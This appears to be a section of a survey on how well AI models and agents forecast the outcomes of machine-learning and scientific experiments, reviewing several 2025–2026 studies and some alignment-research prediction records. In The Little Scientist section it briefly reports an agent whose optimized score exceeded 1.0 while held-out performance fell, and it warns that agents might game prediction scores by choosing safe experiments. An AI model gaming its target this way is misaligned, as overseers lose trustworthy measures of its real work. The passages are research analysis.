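The easiest forecast is a choice between two methods. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of methods from papers at the main AI conferences. Each pair came from one paper that compared both methods on at least three benchmarks, or standard tests. The forecaster read a description of each method, without the results, and predicted which would do better on more of the benchmarks.

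Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarizes earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that people had checked, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended in June 2024. The trained system chose correctly in 77% of them. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right in about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing.

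That description depends on how Wen and colleagues scored the answers. AI models often favor whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked about every pair twice, in both orders, and gave credit only if the model chose the winner both times. A model that guesses at random each time would score 25%. A model that goes by an irrelevant feature, such as the length of an option's description, would choose the same option in both orders and score about 50%. A model that scored 52% could therefore have real knowledge but sometimes answer inconsistently, or it could have no knowledge.

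Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing, to judge 45 of the pairs. Each answer took nine minutes on average. The majority vote of the five researchers was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The experts answered each pair once, so guessing would have given them 50%. The trained system was right on 29 pairs (64.4%). Using only the answers of the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the answers were in, raises the experts' score to 27. The experts plainly found the task hard, but it is less certain that the system was better. If the two sets of answers were independent, chance would produce a gap of seven pairs or more about one time in seven.

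Researchers mostly publish methods that beat their baselines, so a system might do well just by recognizing which method was new. Wen and colleagues found little sign of this, because the system was about as accurate when the older method had won. They also tested it on 33 pairs from the unpublished projects in Si and colleagues' study of ideas before and after execution, and it was right on 21 (63.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 78%). Each of these pairs compared a new idea with a baseline, so the system's score should be judged against always picking whichever side won more often. That strategy would score at least 50% and could score well above it.

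Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs from Papers With Code, a website that ranked published methods on public benchmarks until it shut down. They trained much smaller models and tested them on 869 of the pairs, with the same strict scoring. The test ideas came from the same rankings and the same years as the training ideas, so the models were filling gaps in rankings they partly knew, which is easier than forecasting later work. Mule and colleagues then tried two harder sets. One had 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecules' properties, and the other came from Wen and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and for OpenAI's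 GPT-5:

| Test pairs | Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 77.1 | 71.4 | 61.1 |
| Other fields | 45.7 | 49.1 | 46.0 |
| Wen and colleagues' set | 63.4 | 67.5 | – |

Training put the small model 16 points ahead of GPT-5 on the familiar rankings, but this lead disappeared in other fields. The questions from other fields were also harder because they included very close contests, which Mule and colleagues had left out of the original test. But GPT-5 scored only 15 points lower on these questions, while the directly trained model scored 31 points lower, so much of what the trained model had learned was probably specific to the language benchmarks. The scores on Wen and colleagues' set suggest that some of it applied more widely.

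The version that did best on both of the harder sets often gave bad explanations for its choices, such as that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Someone who relied on its forecasts would learn little about why a method works.

### Predicting the size of an effect

Research teams also want to know how much better a method will be. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, started from middling solutions to eight past contests on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. In one contest, a program had to identify a dog's breed from a photograph. For each contest, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 each proposed and carried out 12 ideas for changing the solution, for a total of 288. Half the ideas had to be sincere attempts to improve the score, and the rest had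 to look reasonable but worsen it, so that the results would vary in both directions. Bansal and colleagues removed ideas with failed runs or unusable forecasts, which left 269.

Bansal and colleagues then gave five models the existing code, its score, the idea and the exact code change, and asked them to predict the new score. Because scores in the eight contests use different units, the researchers measured every change in standard deviations (σ) of the actual changes in the same contest. They plotted the predicted changes against the actual ones and drew the best-fitting straight line.

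They summarized each model's forecasts with two numbers. R² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a sloping line and 0 if no straight line describes them better than a flat one. The slope is the amount by which the prediction rises, on average, when the actual change rises by one unit. A forecaster who always predicted a tenth of the true change would have a perfect R² of 1 but a slope of only 0.1. R² therefore plays the part that discrimination plays for probabilities, and Bansal and colleagues treat the slope as a measure of calibration. The last column of the table follows from the other two numbers:

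| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction | Actual change per 1σ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62σ |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes, because every slope is below 1. When the score rose by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of only about 1.2σ. But an ideal forecaster with incomplete knowledge would show the same pattern. Suppose half of the variance in results comes from things a forecaster can see in the code, and half from things nobody could foresee. The best possible forecast is then the visible part alone. It has an R² of 0.5 and also a slope of 0.5, because the largest changes are mostly those in which the unforeseeable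 part pushed in the same direction.

Anyone who has a forecast and wants to know what to expect needs the opposite line, which gives the average actual change for each unit of predicted change:

$$\text{actual change per unit predicted}=\frac{R^2}{\text{slope}}.$$

For Opus 5.5, this is 0.49/0.61 = 0.80, so when it predicted an improvement 1σ larger, the actual improvement was about 0.8σ larger on average. By this measure, all five models predicted changes that were somewhat too large.

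Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the change in score for 82% of the ideas. About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so a forecaster who always predicted a decline would have been right at most 57% of the time. Direction was easier to predict for larger changes, and many ideas changed the score so little that the direction may have depended on chance. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so nobody knows how well a perfect forecaster would have done.

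It can be hard to foresee whether a change will raise or lower a score, even for the model that proposes it. Ideas that Fable 5.1 meant to improve the score did so 88% of the time, but Kimi K3's did so only 52% of the time. In the dog-breed contest, Astra suggested strengthening the penalty that keeps a model simple when setting its starting point, intending to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a decline of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1σ.

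An R² of 0.49 can still be useful for choosing among many ideas. If predicted and actual changes follow bell curves, the idea a forecaster ranks highest will on average beat the mean by √R², or 70%, of the best idea's margin. Among ten ideas, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Opus 5.5's pick would average 1.08 above it, and a random pick would average no gain. Forecasting is probably harder in real projects, because all of their ideas are sincere attempts to improve the score, which leaves less variation to predict than in this experiment.

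Accuracy differed greatly between contests. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on a contest about detecting toxic comments but 0.39 on one about dog breeds. Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a contest with artificial tabular data to 0.02 on one about classifying leaves. With about 34 ideas per contest, the 95% intervals from the usual formula for Opus 5.5 are roughly 0.88 to 0.97 for toxic comments and 0.13 to 0.63 for dog breeds. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between those two scores, although a few very large changes can inflate R².

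A team that had tested Opus 5.5 only on the toxic-comment contest would expect the model's first choice to achieve 97% of the best idea's gain, but the same formula gives 62% for the dog-breed contest. Both contests involve sorting items into categories, and they are far more alike than most pairs of research projects. A record from one task is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust the same forecaster on the next. It may be more useful for choosing between forecasters, since Opus 5.5 beat Kimi K3 in all eight contests.

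Bansal and colleagues also checked whether models were more optimistic about their own ideas. They measured how far each prediction lay above the model's usual line and compared this gap with the other four models' gaps for the same idea. On average, a model was only 0.01σ more optimistic about its own ideas (95% interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ). The models weren't told who had written each idea, so the result rules out a large preference for their own style of idea but doesn't show how they would judge ideas labeled as their own.

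### Forecasting within a running project

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested forecasts made partway through a project, when the results of earlier experiments are known. The benchmark measures research taste by having one AI model or human expert design experiments while a separate AI agent writes the code and runs them. Each attempt at a task has 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training. The forecasting test used 1,173 of these experiments, from 120 attempts at four tasks. The forecaster read the task, the plan for the next experiment, and the plans and scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt, then predicted the next score.

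Scores in some attempts vary much more than in others, so Jaffe and Sherburn scaled the errors:

$$\text{scaled error}=\frac{|\text{predicted score}-\text{actual score}|}{\text{average change between consecutive earlier scores}}.$$

If the score had been moving by 4 points from one experiment to the next, a forecast that missed by 2 points would have an error of 0.5. Each error was capped at 2 so that a few very bad forecasts would not dominate the average.

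Two simple rules serve as baselines. Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting that it will equal the best so far gave 0.561. Some error is unavoidable because results vary with the random seed. By running 24 experiments nine times each, Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that even perfect knowledge would leave an error of at least 0.211. They report that models have closed half of the gap between the last-score rule and this floor, which implies an error of about 0.41. Measured from the better rule, models have closed about 43% of the gap. The remaining gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the floor doesn't account for variation in how the coding agent carries out the same plan.

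This is better than individual forecasters did in the 2022 tournament, where they only matched a forecast of no change. But Jaffe and Sherburn left out experiments that had failed to run, so the models didn't have to allow for failure, which is common in real research. The four tasks also had fast, reliable scoring.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction because a researcher who can predict some results can save computing for experiments whose results are uncertain. In another part of the study, they made Claude Opus 5.0 reason at length between experiments. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping experiments early. It needed an estimated 1.38 times less computing to reach a given score, but the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. The model also searched the literature more widely, so the study can't show whether recording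 predictions helped.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that forecasts improve the choice of experiments. The researchers collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, such as training small language models or making a finished model run faster. They had Claude Opus 5 predict the gain from each change, with and without records of earlier experiments. They scored its forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes matches the real order exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. In five settings, records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. When the model had to pick three of 16 candidate experiments, it lost an average of 58% less gain from missing the best one if it had the records.

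Wang and colleagues then supplied only records from settings similar to the one under test. Across five settings for training small language models, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Errors in the predicted size of the gain fell by only about 7%, and in one setting they grew. Records from similar settings were thus more useful for ranking experiments than for predicting exact results.

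Records from other settings can also mislead. Wang and colleagues compared the language model with a simple statistical method that predicts by averaging the results of the most similar past experiments. The statistical method usually beat a language model without records when the past experiments came from the same setting, but it did much worse when they came from other settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. In one case, the proposed change was a variant of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so the statistical method predicted that the error would fall by 0.018. But the new setting already used Muon, and the error rose by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted a rise of 0.035.

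Access to records can matter more than which model makes the forecasts. Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models in one setting. The weakest model with records (0.64) ranked the experiments slightly better than the strongest model without them (0.62). Scores are therefore weak evidence of which forecaster has better judgment unless both had the same information.

### Knowing when not to predict

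Sometimes the most useful answer is that nobody can predict the result without doing the experiment. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models and human experts could recognize such cases. Its 405 questions covered experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025. Some questions offered three or four possible answers, some required a number within an acceptable range, and the rest required a written explanation, which another AI model graded against experts' criteria. The models could not search the web.

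The 15 models came from six developers:

- OpenAI: o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2
- Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5
- Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro
- Meta: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B
- Alibaba: Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 235B
- DeepSeek: DeepSeek v3

The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, while experts answering questions in their own specialties got about 20%. Multiple-choice questions made up 40% of the test, so guessing on those alone would have given a score of 10% to 13%. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Most models became less accurate when they wrote their own notes first.

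Sehwag and colleagues published their first results in January 2026, so even the newest of these models is now about a year old. On the leaderboard at Scale Labs, the research group behind the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro is first with 25.3%, followed by Opus 4.5 with 23.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 20.6%. These scores are weak evidence about models from late 2026, especially since forecasts in the TasteVal experiments have improved with newer models.

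Along with each answer, models and experts rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were and how feasible it was to predict the result without the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever ratings they gave. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible. These comparisons measure discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Sehwag and colleagues describe the experts as well calibrated, but a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a stated frequency, so calibration can't be measured from it.

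The ability to tell which answers are likely to be right can matter a great deal even if it leaves average accuracy unchanged. Suppose two forecasters each answer 20% of the questions correctly and give a probability that each answer is right. The first can't tell good answers from bad ones and always says 20%, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. The second says 80% for a fifth of the answers and 5% for the rest, and is well calibrated. This gives a better Brier score of 0.07, and a laboratory could act on the confident answers and run experiments for the others. The real experts can't have been this confident much more often, because with 20% overall accuracy, only about a fifth of the answers can be 80% accurate if the rest are at least 5% accurate.

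The models' poor sense of their own accuracy may not extend to other kinds of research. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models read a report on the data and then compare 18,438 pairs of machine-learning solutions. The models chose correctly 61.5% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues describe their confidence as well calibrated. Differences in subject, format and background information could help explain the contrast with the natural-science questions.

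Laboratories could also have people decide which of a model's forecasts to trust. In Sehwag and colleagues' data, the models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as feasible, but the models' own ratings did not help identify unreliable forecasts.

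## Whether AI agents can forecast their own experiments

Most forecasts in these tests were about experiments that someone else had designed. An agent that does its own research has to forecast experiments it has just invented. It may know more about them than an outsider, but it may also overrate them. Bansal and colleagues found no sign of such self-preference, but the ideas in their study were all changes to an existing program with a fixed score. TasteVal also sets the task in advance. But the agents in Kanke's study chose both the question and the threshold for success.

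### From a new paper to a scored forecast

Kanke picked seven papers on language processing that appeared between 3 August and 24 September 2026, so that the agents would find few follow-up studies to repeat. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Each model attempted each paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of four copies. In a team, two copies drafted experiments independently, a third criticized the drafts, and the fourth, the lead, settled on the final five. One of the 84 attempts produced nothing because the model's provider refused the requests. The other 83 produced five experiments each, for a total of 415.

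Each attempt followed the same steps:

1. The agent read the paper and its code, searched the literature, and planned five small experiments, each with one registered event. An experiment had to run on a single graphics processor within 45 minutes, and the instructions said that it was useful only if nobody could easily guess the outcome.
2. Once the agent could no longer change its plans, it gave each event a probability and ranked the five experiments from most to least worth pursuing.
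3. A fresh copy of each of the six models made the same forecasts and ranking. These judges saw the paper and the five plans, but not the code or the agent's reasoning, and they could not search.
4. A separate executor, either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, tried to carry out every experiment, including those the agent had ranked last. If it failed, the other one tried. Together they completed 412.
5. Kanke's rerun of the code settled whether each registered event had occurred.
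6. Three AI auditors, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, judged whether each experiment had followed its plan and produced valid evidence. They also rated its research value from 0 to 3 and ranked the five experiments from each attempt.

Running the low-ranked experiments is expensive, but it provides results that a working research system usually lacks. The agents in *EviGraph* (2026) also register predictions and test them in small pilots, then carry out only the best-supported direction in full. That is a sensible use of a budget, but it leaves unknown what the abandoned directions would have shown at full scale.

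### What the designer of an experiment knows

The agents' average Brier score of 0.192 beat the base rate's 0.240, but fresh copies of the same models did almost as well, at about 0.198. The 95% interval for the difference of −0.006 runs from −0.021 to 0.009, so the agents may have had no advantage over the fresh copies.

A fresh copy has the same general knowledge and ability as the agent but lacks what the agent learned while designing the experiments, such as how the paper's code works and what earlier studies found. This inside knowledge appears to have helped the agents only a little in foreseeing their results, because the fresh copies achieved about seven-eighths of the agents' improvement on the base rate just by reading the paper and the plans. Similarly, Ning and colleagues found that an agent's explanation of its planned change did not measurably improve their forecaster's predictions.

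Parts of Kanke's design made an advantage hard to find. Each plan had to be complete enough for an executor who had seen none of the agent's reasoning, so the agent had to write down much of what it knew. In the team attempts, the lead made the forecasts, but it had no tools and had not searched the literature or read the code itself. No agent had the chance to learn what a human researcher learns from watching a method fail for weeks. Kanke tested no human forecasters, so the study can't show whether people have more insight into their own experiments.

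The table gives the Brier scores, grouped by the model that designed the experiments. The third column gives the score for always forecasting the true event rate.

| Designer | Events that occurred | Constant forecast | Designer's forecasts | Fresh copy | Average of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.205 |
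| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.187 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.188 |

Only scores in the same row are directly comparable. Luna, one of the two smaller models, did worse than the constant forecast on its own experiments. Opus 5.5 scored 0.170 on the same experiments, working only from the paper and Luna's plans. General forecasting ability evidently mattered more here than having designed the experiment. Across all the experiments, the average of the six judges' probabilities scored 0.179, better than the designers' 0.192. A laboratory could therefore ask several other models how an agent's experiments will turn out.

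### Overconfidence about code and about results

As designers, Fable and Opus gave probabilities that were too low on average, while the other four models gave probabilities that were too high.

Earlier studies of AI agents had found overconfidence nearly everywhere. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three models from late 2025 attempted 100 difficult programming tasks and separate copies of each model estimated the probability that the solutions were correct. When shown the finished code, copies of Gemini 3 Pro gave an average probability of 77%, but only 22% of the solutions worked. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

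Seeing the code didn't help the copies tell good solutions from bad ones. For all three models, estimates made before any work had begun were slightly better at separating successes from failures, although each difference could be due to chance. In one task, a copy first estimated a 45% chance of success because the programmer would need to know an exact setting name without looking it up. Another copy estimated 82% after seeing a plausible-looking solution, but the solution failed. Telling the copies to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

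Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its success, though most could separate likely successes from likely failures better than chance. When failure was costly, the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they took on tasks they should have declined.

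Kanke's models are newer, which may explain part of the contrast. Predicting an experiment's result also mostly requires judging how the world behaves, rather than how good the programmer is, as in predicting whether a program will work. In a programming task, the tests fix what counts as success, but Kanke's agents could set a lower threshold if they expected a small effect.

### Whether agents know which experiments are worth running

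Kanke compared the agents' rankings of five experiments with the auditors' rankings, because no observed event can settle which experiment was most worth running. The agent's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of attempts, compared with 20% for a random pick.

But always picking the experiment that the agent wrote down first would have done about as well. The agent's first choice beat this rule by only 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15), and the two were the same experiment in 47% of attempts. The auditors saw each set of five in random order, so position on the page can't explain their preference for the first-written experiments. Agents apparently tend to start with an idea that the auditors will like, and any benefit from ranking all five afterwards was too small to detect in a study of seven papers. The first choices of fresh copies also matched the auditors'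 about as often as the agents' own did.

The first experiment an agent writes is often an obvious one. Kanke had each of the six models list ten follow-up experiments for every paper, from the paper alone. Of the experiments that agents wrote first, 61% resembled something on one of these lists, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. One paper proposed a faster way of generating text and argued in an appendix that its method was correct. All eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of that argument.

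Agents also tended to prefer experiments that would pass. The registered event occurred for 47% of their first choices and 29% of their last choices. The auditors had a similar preference. They ranked obvious follow-ups higher, and they ranked sound experiments higher if the event had occurred, mostly because the evidence was then clearer. Some of the agreement between agents and auditors may therefore come from a shared preference for safe experiments. By another measure they did not agree, because the agents' first choices were no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

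The quality of the auditors' judgments is also uncertain. When another AI model planted one defect in each of ten completed experiments, the auditors caught eight of the defects by majority vote and raised no false alarms about the ten originals. Pairs of auditors agreed moderately well on research value, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but much less on whether an experiment had followed its plan, with a kappa of 0.09 to 0.32. Two of the three auditors were models that had also proposed and carried out experiments, and all three saw the results before judging value.

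No human researcher checked these labels, so the 38% shows how often agents anticipate the opinions of other AI systems. The Brier scores are more reliable because each event's outcome depended on a computed number, although errors in the executor's code could make that number wrong.

The agents also knew that all five experiments would run regardless of how they ranked them. Kanke suggests that they might think harder if their rankings determined how a limited budget was used.

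### Why a pass rate measures strictness

The four proposals with thresholds of 5 and 8 points show the problem with ignoring the rankings and only counting how often an agent's registered events occur.

The four proposers all started from *AURORA-LM* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), an unusual language model. Its encoder turns text into a sequence of numerical codes, and its decoder turns those codes back into text. A third network, trained afterwards, generates new codes by gradually removing noise. The decoder learned from the encoder's codes, but it receives the third network's imperfect predictions when the system writes. The proposers reasonably asked whether these prediction errors damage the text more than random errors of the same size.

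The three AI reviewers read all four results as support for this idea. But if the predictions were scored by pass rate, three would be successes and one a failure, and the failure would count against the agent that set the 8-point threshold.

Suppose an agent expects the measured difference to be about 6 points, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. From this one belief it can derive a probability for any event it might register:

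| Registered event | Probability | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Difference above 0 points | 93% | 0.06 |
| Difference above 5 points | 60% | 0.24 |
| Difference above 8 points | 31% | 0.21 |
| Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 5 points | 23% | 0.18 |
| Difference above 14 points | 2% | 0.02 |

The fourth row assumes a standard error of 2 points, so the measured difference would have to exceed 8.9. The agent understands the experiment equally well in every row, but its pass rate could be anywhere from 2% to 93%. Its raw Brier score also depends on the threshold and is best at the two extremes, where the answer is nearly certain.

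Kanke's agents differed in how strict a test they set. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required one end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold (122 of their 140 experiments), while the other four models rarely did (15 of 275). Among the experiments the auditors judged sound, the event occurred in 22% of those with this requirement and in 45% of those with a plain threshold. Different models favored the two forms, so some of this gap may come from differences in the questions the models asked.

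Events occurred in 52% of the sound experiments from Fable and Opus and 25% of those from Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so pass rate favors Fable and Opus. But Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the 126 experiments that reviewers considered both non-obvious and a step beyond the original paper. Although events occurred less often in these experiments, the experiments were at least as likely as the others to be sound, valuable and new. An agent that avoided them to protect its pass rate would therefore give up some of its best work. However, the reviewers more often recommended a larger follow-up study for experiments from Fable and Opus.

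Half of the sound experiments whose predicted event did not occur still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. A fifth of those whose event did occur were inconclusive. For example, an agent might register a prediction that a method will improve accuracy by more than zero, then see a gain so small that noise could explain it.

### Predicted ranges in The Little Scientist

An agent can also predict a range for the result, which removes the need for a threshold. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built a system in which GLM-4.7, an older Chinese model, wrote a program to find short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. Before each experiment, the agent had to write a hypothesis and a predicted range for the program's next score. It then changed the code and compared the prediction with the result.

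The system produced a program that beat STREME, a standard tool, on 132 sets of DNA sequences. The average scores were 0.842 and 0.803, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Smith had assumed that the scientific method was responsible and preregistered a test of that assumption. In the test, agents worked under different versions of the procedure, most of which left out one or more steps. Each version had about ten runs. These are the results for the versions with predictions and, in the last row, the version without them:

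| Version | Scores inside the predicted range | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 49% | 0.803 |
| Full procedure with a compulsory worksheet | 56% | 0.818 |
| Feedback reduced to an overall score | 59% | 0.843 |
| No notes on causes kept between rounds | 61% | 0.861 |
| No comparison of predictions with results | 32% | 0.857 |
| No predictions | – | 0.848 |

Between 32% and 61% of the scores fell inside the predicted ranges. A hit rate of 49% isn't bad in itself, since an agent may have meant a range to be right about half the time. But in four of the five versions, most misses were below the range, so the agents expected better programs than they wrote. Their predictions didn't become more accurate during a run, although most versions made the agent review its past mistakes.

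The agents that Ning and colleagues studied had to give ranges with an 80% chance of containing the result, which makes their calibration easier to judge. Only 33 of 59 ranges (56%) contained it. The agents stated a full set of testable predictions in 59 of 60 proposals when a form asked for them, and in none of 60 ordinary proposals. But they predicted the direction of the effect no better with the form (57.6% correct) than without it (59.6%).

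The average best score was 0.045 higher when predictions were removed from Smith's procedure, but this doesn't show that predictions do harm, because with ten runs per version Smith could reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more. Leaving out any other single step also raised the score, by 0.040 to 0.058, so the agents may have done better because they had less to read and fill in. The version without predictions also omitted notes on expected obstacles. The highest-scoring version, at 0.891, gave the agent only the problem, the scoring rules, a starting program and its last attempt. On separate test data, however, the best program from this version was no better than the best from the full procedure.

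Predictions might be more useful if an agent uses them to choose between explanations. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps several rival causal models of what it is studying. It looks for an experiment on which the models' predictions differ most, records those predictions, and then revises the models whose predictions failed. A failed prediction therefore counts against a particular model, whereas Smith's agent predicted a single score, and many things could have been responsible when the score was too low. On a benchmark of invented physical laws, the system raised the average score for GPT-5.5's explanations from 52% to 75% and used about a quarter fewer experiments. That comparison covers the whole procedure, and the recorded predictions are only one part of it.

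Smith also warns against scoring agents on the quality of their predictions, because this would give them a second target to optimize, and they could succeed at it without improving their programs. This had already happened with the first target in one of Smith's runs, where the score the agent was trying to raise climbed above 1.0 while the program's score on separate test data fell from 0.844 to 0.699.

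Smith didn't test agents that were rewarded for accurate predictions, so the warning remains a plausible conjecture. Like a human researcher, such an agent could improve its record by sticking to changes with predictable effects. Kanke's agents leaned towards obvious experiments that were likely to pass, even without any reward for doing so. The danger is smaller if people use the scores only to decide how far to trust an agent's next forecast, not to train or select agents.

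## Recorded predictions in alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. Many of their judgments are about systems that nobody has built yet, and few researchers keep a scored record. But since 2023, some have written down what they expected from particular experiments or papers. Several of these forecasts were good, though deciding afterwards what had happened, or what it meant, was often harder than making the forecast.

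### Editing a maze-solving network

In early 2023, Alex Turner and his team were studying a neural network that guides a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a block of 25 squares at the top right, so a network that had learned to find cheese would have behaved the same as one that had learned to go to the top right. The team moved the cheese elsewhere to see where the mouse would go, and edited the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each step, to see whether they could redirect the mouse. Turner favored shard theory, which holds that trained agents have several drives that different situations activate, rather than one overall goal.

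Each team member had recorded predictions throughout the project. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted before any results were published, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) invited readers to do the same, especially those who might later say they had known all along. He promised to publish the results whatever they were, and asked readers not to treat publication as a sign that the methods had worked. This removes much of the advantage that Shah saw in forecasting finished papers. Readers could still infer something from the questions, since few people would ask about editing 0.01% of a network's activations unless they thought it might work.

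Two readers gave these probabilities:

| Event | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| A simple classifier can read the cheese's position from the middle of the network | 60% | 70% |
| Editing at most 0.01% of activations sends the mouse to chosen places | 15% | 35% |
| Editing at most 1% of activations does so | 22% | 80% |
| No such edit is possible | 75% | 7% |

The first reader had already talked with the team about the results and tried to disregard what they had said.

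The team found that the network pursued different goals in different situations. Eleven of its channels, each a grid of artificial neurons covering the whole maze, tracked the cheese's position, and the team could partly control the mouse by changing them. Neither reader had expected the network to have a single goal, so finding several shouldn't have surprised them. The first reader had more reason to be surprised that the team could steer the mouse.

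The first reader's score depends on whether "partly" controlling the mouse counts as a "yes". Turner had asked whether the team could "easily" steer it to a range of destinations in at least 75% of random mazes. If a resolver accepts partial control through edits of up to 1%, the first reader's Brier penalty is 0.61 and the second's is 0.04. If the resolver says "no", the penalties are 0.05 and 0.64.

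Other questions were about what the team would conclude, such as whether the network combined a drive towards the cheese with one towards the corner. The second reader wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a probability. The objection was fair, because the team's leader believed in multiple drives and the team itself would have been deciding whether it had found any.

### Ten predictions about one paper

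Much of the later forecasting concerned sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a language model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature stands for something people can recognize, such as a famous bridge or a tendency to flatter.

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, a critic of this kind of research, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on the method would do. The paper came out later that month, and Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, resolved the predictions himself. The last two columns of the table give each item's contribution to the score he gave the paper and its Brier penalty:

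| What the paper would do | Forecast | Did it? | Points for the paper | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show features that look convincing to the eye | 99% | yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Change the model's behavior in convenient cases | 95% | yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tune a model through the features and beat standard methods | 20% | no | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
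| Make a model forget abilities that its intended use doesn't need | 20% | no | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Find and fix a harmful behavior present in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | no | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Find and fix a new fault absent from that data | 5% | no | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Detect unusual inputs without further training | 15% | no | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | no | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
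| Make arbitrary edits to a model by hand | 5% | no | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 3.74 expected | 3 | −0.74 | 0.2226 |

Everything that Casper had considered more likely than not happened, and nothing else on the list did. He still concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. His rule gave it 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and took away *p* points for each thing it didn't do. With *y* as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", each item contributes

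$$y(1-p)-(1-y)p = y-p,$$

so the total is the number of things the paper did minus the sum of the probabilities, 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

The rule therefore measures how the paper did relative to Casper's expectations, not how good his forecasts were. The same paper would have scored +3 if he had given every item 0%, and −7 if he had given every item 100%. One reader compared the result to a share price that falls because a profitable company earned less than investors expected.

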